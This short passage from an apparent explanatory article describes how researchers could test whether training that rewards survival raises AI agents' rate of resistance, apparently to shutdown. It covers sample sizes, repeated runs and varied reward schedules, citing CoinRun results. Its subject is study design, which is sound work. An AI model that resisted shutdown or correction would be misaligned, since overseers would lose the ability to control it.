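Researchers would need many trials to detect a small effect. If rewarding survival raised the rate of resistance from 5 to 10 per cent, they would need about 435 trials in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because runs of the same method can produce different results, as they did for Piche and colleagues. And they should vary how often training rewards survival, because changing only 2 per cent of the levels altered what the CoinRun agents pursued.
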